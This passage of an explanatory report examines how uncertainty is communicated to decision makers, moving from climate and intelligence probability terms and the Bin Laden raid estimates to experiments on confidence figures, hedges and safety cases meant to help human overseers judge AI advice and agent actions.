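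The way researchers tested NEWS does apply to AI systems. The Royal College of Physicians cites a Scottish study of 2,003 patients with sepsis, in which 5.5% of those with a first total of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8 and 27.6% at 9 or more. Staff can act on a total when they know the risk that goes with it. A developer who wants overseers to act on an amber grade could publish how often actions with that grade turned out to be harmful, wrong or unwanted. Developers could also use the Portsmouth method to measure how many extra interruptions a separate safety trigger causes for each harmful action it catches.

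### Judging the parts before the whole

*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes the mediating assessments protocol, a method for decisions in which the components are judgements instead of measurements. Before a company decides whether to buy another firm, for example, its leaders list the few assessments that the decision depends on. People then make each assessment from the facts, as independently of the others as possible. The leaders discuss the overall decision only after all the assessments are complete, and they may then use their intuition.

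The protocol is meant to keep an early overall impression from influencing every later judgement. An executive who already likes a new AI system may interpret ambiguous safety results too favourably. Separate teams would therefore report on safety, correctness and user benefit before anyone recommended whether to release the system.

The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect and comes from job interviews, where scoring candidates on separate traits predicts performance better than an unstructured conversation. Kahneman designed such an interview for the Israeli army in the 1950s, in which interviewers scored six traits one at a time. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he reports that the sum of the six scores predicted soldiers' performance much better than the previous interviewers' overall judgements had. To his surprise, the interviewers' intuitive rating after scoring all six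 traits did as well as the sum. Dawes's results would suggest relying on the formula, but the army's experience suggests that an overall judgement can be useful if it comes after the separate ones.

An engineer with seconds for each approval prompt can't follow such a protocol, but an executive with weeks to decide on a release can. The protocol also gives a reason to doubt the design that shows a summary above its components, because someone who has already seen an amber 42% may no longer judge the components independently. A report for a slow, important decision should probably show the components first.

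## Likelihood and confidence stated separately: climate, intelligence and AI safety reports

Some of the written reports that ministers, presidents and company directors use to make decisions describe uncertainty on two scales. Likelihood is how probable a statement is, and confidence is how good a basis the experts have for that judgement. For example, the agent's estimate of an 85% chance that its deletion is safe is a likelihood, and it deserves more confidence if the agent has searched the company's code. In machine learning, by contrast, a confidence score is itself an estimate of likelihood.

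### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments. In its 2007 report, the physical scientists mostly stated likelihoods, while the authors who wrote about impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out how all authors should use both, to make the reports consistent.

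Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and how far experts agree. No formula turns these judgements into a level. Likelihood has seven terms, each with a range of probabilities. The table sets them beside the terms that American intelligence agencies use under Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees those agencies.)

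| IPCC term | Probability | Intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | above 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | above 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

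An 85% chance is "very likely" to an intelligence analyst but only "likely" to a climate scientist. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

The IPCC's 2013 report on climate physics states with "medium confidence" that 1983–2012 was "likely" the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 30-year period in 1,400 years. "Likely" means a chance above 66%, and "medium confidence" means that the supporting evidence and agreement are of middling strength. A reader can't tell whether the 66% already accounts for the medium confidence or should be lowered because of it. Drawing on an analysis of three later IPCC reports and interviews with their authors, *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) attributes inconsistent use of the two scales to authors interpreting the relationship between them in two fundamentally different ways.

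### What readers take the words to mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, four of them slightly altered, and estimate the probability the authors meant. Some participants saw only the words, others could click a button to see the IPCC's list of numerical ranges, and the rest saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence. The table gives the median estimates, with the first two groups combined.

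| Term | IPCC's meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Participants interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and a quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The button helped less. When participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that a term could mean, about 14% of the ranges from those with the button were within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6% from those without it. Readers of other reports may also miss details that are one click away.

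The misreading also occurs outside the United States. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University's account, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

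Another remedy is to redefine the words to match ordinary usage. Budescu and others derived new ranges from how American participants used four of the terms in daily life, then checked them against readings from Australia and the United Kingdom. About 40% of readings fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Most readings still fell outside the new ranges, which is a strong reason to print the number.

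Such misreadings can change a decision. Suppose an agent reports that harm is "very unlikely", meaning below 10%, and an engineer counts harm as a loss of 20 and refusing the action as a loss of 5. She should allow the action, because its expected loss from harm is less than 2. If she takes the words to mean 33%, she calculates an expected loss of 6.6 and refuses. If she takes them to mean 17%, the median interpretation when the sentence included numbers, she calculates 3.4 and correctly allows it.

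### Two statements, two sentences

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) points out that this could have meant that the analysts thought the claim 90% likely to be true, or that they thought it only 60% likely but most of them agreed that it was probably true. The difference would matter to a president deciding whether to invade.

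Under Directive 203, analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University (2024) traces the rule to complaints from senior readers about confusing statements. In response, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to state likelihood and confidence separately. IPCC reports, by contrast, often put both in one sentence.

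The rule did not end the confusion. Stating confidence in a separate sentence can't help much if agencies haven't agreed on what confidence means. The university's review, which covers events up to April 2019, found that agencies were still issuing new instructions in December 2018. They had disagreed about what makes confidence high, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports.

The review also treats some combinations as nonsense, such as a low-confidence forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. But Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, gave President George W. Bush much the same combination in 2007. He had no doubt that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but he reported that conclusion with low confidence because he could find no other part of such a programme. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required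 evidence of an imminent threat.

Hayden's combination makes sense if his certainty came from general knowledge instead of evidence about this programme. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, which might be because few people have it or because several tests came back negative. An agent could likewise say a deletion has a 97% chance of being safe because most deletions are, without having looked at this database.

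The combat experiments suggest that an approval screen should show "85%" and "code not yet searched" together, and it can do so while following Directive 203. The engineer can see from the second phrase what is missing, which "moderate confidence" would not show.

### The estimates before the Bin Laden raid

In spring 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The leader of the CIA's search team put the chance that he was there at 95%. Most advisers put it at about 80%, the CIA's Michael Morell at 60%, and some at only 30% or 40%. Obama complained that the figures gave him more confusion instead of certainty, and concluded that the odds were about 50/50. Even James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, confused likelihood with confidence when he called these estimates percentages of confidence.

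Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that the spread of estimates should not have affected the decision whether to raid. If one urn has 40% red marbles and another has 80%, someone who picks an urn at random and draws a marble has a 60% chance of red, and should bet as he would on a single urn with 60% red marbles. By the same reasoning, if estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% are equally credible, the president should act on their average, 69%. The lowest estimate deserved less weight because it came from a team instructed to argue against the evidence.

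The average is right only if the advisers share the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. If the two findings are independent, Bayes' law gives a combined probability of about 84%, far above either estimate. Averaging reports from AI reviewers that have read different files could go wrong in the same way.

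An average also hides the reasons for disagreement. When Obama asked why Morell's figure was lower, Morell explained that his work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The explanation helped the president judge the estimates, though he could not tell from their spread alone which option was better.

A leader choosing between acting and not acting now needs to know the likelihood. When the choice is between acting now and waiting, Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend also stating "responsiveness" separately, or how far new information might move the estimate within a set time. They describe three situations in which the estimated chance that Bin Laden is in the house is currently 70%, but which differ in how that estimate might change over the next month. Suppose that raiding the wrong house counts as a loss of 60 and leaving Bin Laden alone as a loss of 40.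 A raid now has an expected loss of 0.30 × 60 = 18, compared with 0.70 × 40 = 28 for no raid.

| Prospects for the next month | Possible new estimates | Expected loss, raid now | Expected loss, wait and then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new sources | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 18 | 18 |
| Small shifts likely | 80% (75% chance), 50% (20%), 0% (5%) | 18 | 13 |
| Decisive news possible | 100% (35% chance), 70% (50%), 0% (15%) | 18 | 9 |

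Waiting is worth up to 9 if decisive news is possible and nothing if there are no new sources. Any drawback of delay, such as the risk that Bin Laden escapes, reduces that gain. In every case the possible new estimates must average 70%, the current estimate, so an analyst who expects her estimate to rise should raise it now.

Responsiveness seems to have mattered in the actual decision. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to find other ways to learn who lived there. By spring they had run out of feasible options, and each week of delay made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance. At al-Kibar, analysts were more certain and agreed more, but the reactor was years away from producing material for weapons and they could still learn more about it, so waiting carried little risk.

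For the engineer, "a two-minute search of the code could settle this" is a statement of responsiveness.

### What a statement of confidence changes

In their 2018 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. To test whether decision makers use all three, they had 223 military officers and civilian officials at the National War College in Washington read scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a certain compound, and described the reliability of the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and whether further investigation could substantially change the estimate. The researchers varied the probability and the three descriptions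 at random.

Probability, disagreement and responsiveness each affected support for action, but the effect of reliability narrowly missed statistical significance. Responsiveness had by far its largest effect on whether participants wanted to gather more information before acting. The table shows their average agreement with gathering more information first, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
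|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants were readiest to act when analysts agreed and expected to learn little more. Disagreement made participants want to wait when the estimate was unlikely to change, but made no detectable difference when it could change. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule. It fits poorly with their earlier argument, because a leader gains little from waiting for information that won't change the estimate. A leader might still want time to build agreement, or might doubt the analysts' forecast of what they could learn.

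The experiment shows that such statements change professionals' judgements, but it can't show whether they improve them, because the scenarios had no correct answers. It also suggests that readers can use several aspects of confidence when a report describes each in plain words. Untrained people can also rate these aspects separately. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three aspects for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied systematically from question to question. The intelligence agencies' trouble may therefore come more from combining every aspect into a single rating of "low", "moderate" or "high" than from limits in readers' abilities.

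A statement of confidence doesn't correct a badly calibrated likelihood. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports a large survey in which civilian and military officials, both American and foreign, were too sure of their probability estimates. Giving a likelihood and three aspects of confidence for each of safety, correctness and user benefit would also take twelve statements. An executive with weeks to decide could read them all, but for an engineer at an approval prompt, the likelihoods and the single most useful check are probably enough.

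### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one whose main claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support the main one: that the model would give attackers no real help with conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

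Barrett and colleagues assess confidence with a method called Assurance 2.0. Reviewers first check that the conclusion follows from the supporting claims. They then look for "defeaters", specific doubts that could undermine the argument, and either refute them, change the system or the argument, or accept a small remaining risk. Only then do they assign a probability to each part and combine the parts. Barrett and colleagues obtained some of these probabilities by having language models act as a panel of experts, so that outsiders could repeat the process.

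Overall confidence falls quickly as the number of parts grows. For a fragment of the case with seven parts, overall confidence of 95% required 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993⁷ is about 95%. With 95% confidence in each part, overall confidence would be only 70%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that experts can justify 99.3% for claims about future attacks, and they expect confidence in a complete case to be lower than in the fragment. The arithmetic assumes that every part is necessary and that the parts are independent. Independent arguments for the same claim would raise confidence instead. If two arguments were each 80% likely to be sound and either was enough, the claim would have 96% support.

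Specialists can use the figures to see which doubt to investigate, even if the total isn't believable. In an example with made-up numbers, confidence in one claim starts at 17%. Refuting a doubt about whether novel attacks can go undetected for weeks would raise it to 25%. Refuting a different doubt, about whether staff would shut the system down under commercial pressure, would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues agree with Assurance 2.0's creators that the numbers are more useful for such comparisons than for any absolute total.

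Executives and regulators have to approve or refuse deployment, often with little time or technical training. Barrett and colleagues mention a workshop at which British regulators from several industries described a shortage of technical experts. For these readers, they propose a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and numerical confidence, with a short text explaining the ratings. Agreement counts as high only if reviewers with different incentives, such as regulators, have examined the case thoroughly.

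In their example, the numerical confidence is low even though the case has passed the logical checks, and they expect an executive to ask why. This is an advantage over a single grade, which could hide the conflict. But an executive might also discount the low number because the ratings for evidence, argument and agreement are good.

All four ratings also assess the argument rather than the likelihood of harm. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is at most 1% a year. If the chance would be 10% when that claim is false, the overall chance is at most 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1.5%. If an attack would be certain when the claim is false, the overall chance could be nearly 6%. An executive therefore needs to know both how likely the argument is to fail and what could happen if it does. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding a curve that shows the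 probability of different amounts of harm, but their method can't yet produce one.

They recommend testing such diagrams in randomised trials with the intended readers, run by people who did not design the diagrams. Researchers could model a trial on the National War College scenarios, showing executives the same safety case with different ratings to see which ratings change the decision to deploy. To find out whether the diagrams improve decisions, they would also need cases with a known best answer, like the purchases in the sports-team experiment.

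## A single confidence figure beside AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice have tested only reports about correctness. The system gives an answer and a figure for how likely it is to be right, and a person decides whether to follow the answer. People who can't use that one figure well are unlikely to do better with separate figures for safety, correctness and user benefit.

In an early experiment, McGuirl and Sarter tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing (*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, 2006). Ice can make an aircraft stall, and ice on the tail calls for nearly the opposite response to ice on the wings, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continuously updated display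 of its confidence, including the recent trend. Pilots with the updated display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Overall reliability is the same for every case, so it can't help a pilot tell when the aid is wrong. A figure that changes from case to case can help if it tends to be lower when the aid is wrong. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

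### Following more advice, or better advice

A confidence display can change how much advice people follow and which advice they follow. In the terms used in the combat experiments, response bias shifts when people follow more of both right and wrong advice, and sensitivity increases when they follow more right advice and less wrong advice.

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which 95 people estimated apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw a curve of possible rents, which was narrow, wide, lopsided or double-peaked. The curve seems to have changed only how much people relied on the prediction. They moved closer to it when they saw a curve, whatever the curve's shape or width, although a wide curve is a reason to give the prediction less weight. The researchers used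 the model's predictions as the "true" rents when they awarded bonuses, so the experiment can't show whether people's estimates became more accurate.

In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people did significantly better with AI advice than alone only when they also saw how reliable the AI was likely to be in each case. The 272 American participants judged from census data whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. Participants working alone were right 78.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for those who saw only the AI's predictions and 79.6% for those who were also told that the AI was 80% accurate. Accuracy reached 82.5%, slightly above the AI's own 80%, when each prediction came with a confidence figure. It reached 81.5% when participants instead saw how often the AI was right about similar people.

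However, most confidence displays had no detectable effect in a skin-cancer experiment. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, showed 50 people without medical training 15 pictures of moles, three of which were cancerous. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The AI judged 12 of the 15 correctly. Each participant saw one of four displays, and the table shows what happened when participants and the AI disagreed.

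| Display | Example | Did people switch to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident? | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | None | No detectable link | 8 of 18 |
| Raw percentage | "82" | No detectable link | 12 of 24 |
| Calibrated percentage | "72" | No detectable link | 14 of 23 |
| Calibrated frequencies | Of 100 similar cases, the AI would call 72 benign, and 51 of those would be benign | Yes | 12 of 21 |

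People's reliance followed the AI's confidence only when it was shown as frequencies, and no display detectably reduced over-reliance. With about a dozen people per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The frequency wording also added a second number, which is 51 at 72% confidence and would be about 90 at 95%. This number falls faster than the confidence, and that larger drop may have helped as much as the switch from percentages to frequencies.

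Participants' accuracy rose from 53% before they saw the AI's answer to 67% afterwards, but they would have reached 80% by always following the AI. The published counts imply that, over all four displays, participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about half the time, whether it was right or wrong.

Behzad and colleagues' participants had ten practice cases and learned the right answer after every decision. Cao and colleagues gave no feedback, so their participants could not learn how often advice with a confidence of 72 was right. This may explain why a plain percentage helped in the first experiment but not in the second, although the tasks also differed in difficulty.

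### Why calibration alone may not help

Calibrating the skin-cancer model lowered its average confidence from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy on the 15 pictures. But a participant who sees "72" instead of "82" can't tell that the number is more accurate, and the cases fall in much the same order under both versions.

The confidence figure also matters only if it could change what the reader does. Working alone, participants were right little more than half the time, so if they only wanted the right label, most would have done best to follow the AI whether the figure was 70% or 95%.

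People who check their own skin want more than the right label, though. If missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit to a doctor, they should go whenever the chance of cancer is above 1/11, or about 9%. When an AI is 72% confident that a mole is benign, the chance of cancer is 28%, so they should see a doctor even though the label is "benign". In their first answers, participants called 59% of the pictures cancer, although the researchers had told them that cancer was much less common, and 321 of their 353 mistakes were false alarms. These false alarms count as errors when measuring accuracy, but some may have been sensible caution.

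The same calculation applies to analysts who watch a company's network for attacks. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes showing analysts a calibrated probability and a recommendation based on the threshold C<sub>FP</sub>/(C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>), where C<sub>FP</sub> is the loss from a false alarm and C<sub>FN</sub> is the loss from a missed attack. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, analysts should investigate any alert with more than about a 9% probability of being an attack.

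Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on recorded network traffic, with fixed rules in place of human analysts. They assumed that analysts who see ordinary confidence figures investigate only above 70%, and that analysts who see the new display follow the 9% threshold. The second rule misses far fewer attacks because its threshold is lower, but the simulation doesn't show that real analysts would follow either rule.

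Their design also marks probabilities between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and recommends investigating those alerts whatever the threshold. With a threshold of 9%, this rule never changes a decision, because those alerts would be investigated anyway. An analyst's hard cases are near 9%, where a small error in the estimate would change what she should do. For an engineer who considers harm 100 times as bad as a check, the hard cases are near 1%. An approval screen could show that threshold beside the probability, so that she doesn't take "2% chance of harm" as a reason to skip the check.

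Experts can also misread uncertainty about quantities they know well. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. In some versions, a shaded band showed the range in which the true value should fall 95% of the time, and users could press a button to read that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

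The researchers asked participants to pick out certain days and scored their answers from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed days and wrong ones. Scores averaged at least 0.94 for finding days that needed a change of plan, about 0.7 for reading the forecasts, and between 0.28 and 0.50 for finding the days when the forecasts were most or least certain. Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale when the band appeared. Lower confidence might be appropriate for an uncertain forecast, but it doesn't help a planner much if she can't tell which days the uncertainty affects.

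### Confidence that fits the overseer's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that an overseer's judgement can also make a calibrated figure misleading. Suppose an agent is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, and 70 are right. An engineer reads them and agrees with 50, of which 45 are right, and doubts the other 50, of which 25 are right.

| Engineer's view | Answers | Right | Agent's figure | Figure adjusted to her view |
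|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 50 | 45 | 70% | 90% |
| Doubts | 50 | 25 | 70% | 50% |

An AI agent's confidence figure is too low when a human overseer agrees with its advice and too high when she doubts it, so the figure misleads her most when she is deciding whether to overrule the agent.

The researchers' proof concerned ideal decision makers, so it did not establish whether alignment matters to real ones. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this with about 700 people who played an online card game with an AI's help. People tended to make better decisions when the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. Adjusting the AI's confidence to account for the players' confidence improved both the alignment and their decisions.

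How much such an adjustment helps depends on what the person knows. In the skin-cancer experiment, the counts imply that the AI was right 83% of the time when participants' first answers agreed with it and 77% of the time when they didn't, so disagreement was only a weak sign that the AI was wrong. But on one picture, 86% of participants recognised a cancer that the AI had called benign with a raw confidence of 94%, which made disagreement a strong sign of error there. An average over all the pictures doesn't show this case, where the human check was most valuable.

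Adjusting confidence in this way requires an overseer to form an opinion before she sees the AI's figure. A doctor reading a scan can do that, but an engineer approving dozens of commands an hour probably won't. The system could at least record which kinds of command the engineer has overruled and how often she was right.

### Hedges in place of numbers

Language models can also express doubt in ordinary sentences. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. One of these groups saw a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." on half the answers, and another saw an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". The researchers hedged answers at random, so a hedge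 gave no information about whether an answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. However, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear".

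Even random hedges could help here because people relied heavily on an AI that was wrong half the time. People without an AI did best overall. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0% of people who saw its unhedged answers were right, compared with 64.7% of those without an AI. When the AI was right, seeing its answer raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%. By these figures, access to the AI would improve accuracy only if it were right more than about 75% of the time.

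A similar calculation suggests when to hedge. Within the first-person group, hedging an answer lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 when the AI was wrong, so a hedge improves accuracy only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. These estimates are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but they are a reason for developers not to hedge every answer from a fairly accurate system. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

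If random hedges help only by making people more cautious, well-placed hedges should help more. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose and placed one. They said whether they would accept each placement. Only about 36% of the placements were right.

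| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece placed | 79% | 57% |
| Message, description and hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

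With the original message alone, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Hedges helped a great deal when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to add them, which no working system could do. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did harm, cutting acceptance of right placements by 18 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 7, compared with the description alone. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on these placements, so its hedges were no better targeted than random ones.

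The harm from such hedges grows as the system becomes more accurate. A decision counts as good here if the participant accepted a correct placement or did not accept a wrong one. By this measure, the hedges lowered the share of good decisions from about 56% to 54%. If 90% of the placements had been correct and participants had reacted the same way, the share would have fallen from 75% to 59%.

The precise description reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged. It said only what the model had done, which participants could compare with the instruction, and included no statement of confidence. An engineer might similarly learn more from "this will permanently delete 40,000 records" than from "I'm not sure this is what you wanted", unless the agent's doubts are well targeted. Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do with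 recorded placements, so the effect could be larger or smaller in live work.

An answer can also give the wrong impression of confidence without an explicit hedge or figure. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, readers got better at judging the models' accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. The tone and length of an answer can therefore affect how much readers trust it even when a confidence figure appears beside it.

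### When the confidence figure is wrong

People can respond to confidence figures, so inaccurate figures can mislead them. Behzad and colleagues deliberately made half of the AI's errors overconfident. People who saw a confidence figure beside the prediction followed the AI's low-confidence errors less often than people who saw only the prediction, but followed its overconfident errors more often. Showing the figure still raised average accuracy, but it could have increased the total loss if the overconfident errors had been the most harmful ones.

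A developer might try to prevent this by warning users that the figures are badly calibrated. Li and colleagues (2024) tested such warnings. Their first experiment found that miscalibrated confidence made people rely on the AI less appropriately and decide worse, and that people had trouble noticing the miscalibration. In their second, telling people how well calibrated the AI was helped them notice the problem. But they then trusted a miscalibrated AI less and rejected too much of its good advice, so their decisions did not improve.

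If an agent has been right in only 70% of the past cases where it reported 95% confidence, the developer can show 70% instead. This is more useful to an overseer than a general warning that the figures are wrong, which doesn't include the correct ones. A warning makes more sense when the developer has too few past cases to correct the figure, though leaving the figure out may be better still.

### Naming the kind of doubt

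Two cases can have the same confidence figure for different reasons. A patient's condition may have several accepted treatments that are about equally good (aleatoric uncertainty), or the AI may have data on too few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty). In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians whether an AI that prescribes drugs should treat these situations differently.

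In the United States, a bill in Congress would let AI systems qualify as prescribers, and a pilot programme in Utah already lets an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American prescribers, most from one university hospital system. Three quarters were physicians, 22% nurse practitioners and 3% physician assistants. Although 86% already used AI in their work, few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's approval. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

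The survey asked about a mechanism that stops the AI and refers a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. About 67% of respondents would not permit AI prescribing without it. They also compared calibrated and uncalibrated versions of the mechanism with an AI that never refers cases, rating each from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The calibrated version averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. Respondents apparently considered badly calibrated referrals more dangerous than none, perhaps because clinicians might assume that any case the AI didn't refer was safe.

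LaRocco and colleagues then presented one scenario for each kind of uncertainty, without using the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", and asked whether the two called for different kinds of review. Of the respondents, 59.8% said the two needed fundamentally different approaches, 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would treat them the same way, and 7.6% were unsure. The survey also asked what the AI should show a clinician once it had referred the case.

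| Preferred content | Several reasonable treatments | Too few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options, with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation, only the patient's data | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The share of respondents who preferred no recommendation tripled when the AI lacked experience with similar patients, a statistically significant increase. LaRocco and colleagues had argued that an AI should show no recommendation in that situation, because clinicians might defer to one without a sound basis. Fewer than half of the respondents agreed, and more than a third still wanted to see the options.

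The survey measured stated preferences. Nobody treated a patient or chose a drug for a test case, so it can't show that clinicians make better choices when an AI withholds its recommendation. The skin-cancer participants, for example, might well have said they wanted a confidence figure, yet it made no detectable difference for most of them. Respondents also compared the two scenarios directly, which may have made the contrast more obvious than it would be in a busy clinic. A real system would have to distinguish between the kinds of uncertainty, which current methods often fail to do. LaRocco and colleagues add that people with strong views may have been more likely to respond, and that the results probably lean negative.

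Respondents also rated responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 5, for a patient's serious reaction to a drug that the AI had prescribed. When the AI had referred the case and the clinician had agreed with it, respondents held the clinician 0.16 points less responsible if the AI had been highly confident. The effect is small, but it suggests that a confidence figure may influence how people assign blame as well as which advice they follow.

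A more direct test would give clinicians cases with a known best treatment and vary what the AI shows when it has seen few similar patients. Researchers could also show the particular cause of the doubt instead of its general category. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes work on explaining in words why a fact-checking model is uncertain, for example because two pieces of evidence conflict.

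## What a language model can report about its own work

Separate scores for safety, correctness and user benefit help an overseer only if the system can tell the three apart. If it repeats one number under three labels, the overseer learns no more than they would from a single score. Each score also has to reflect something real about the case, which depends on how the system produces it.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

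A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Developers can take a confidence figure from these probabilities or get one in three other ways.

| Source | How a developer gets the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer | How strongly the model favours those words at that point in the text |
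| Repeated sampling | Ask the same question several times and count the matching answers | How stable the answer is |
| Verbalized confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | What the model writes in reply to that question |
| Second model | Have another model rate the answer | How good the answer looks to the other model |

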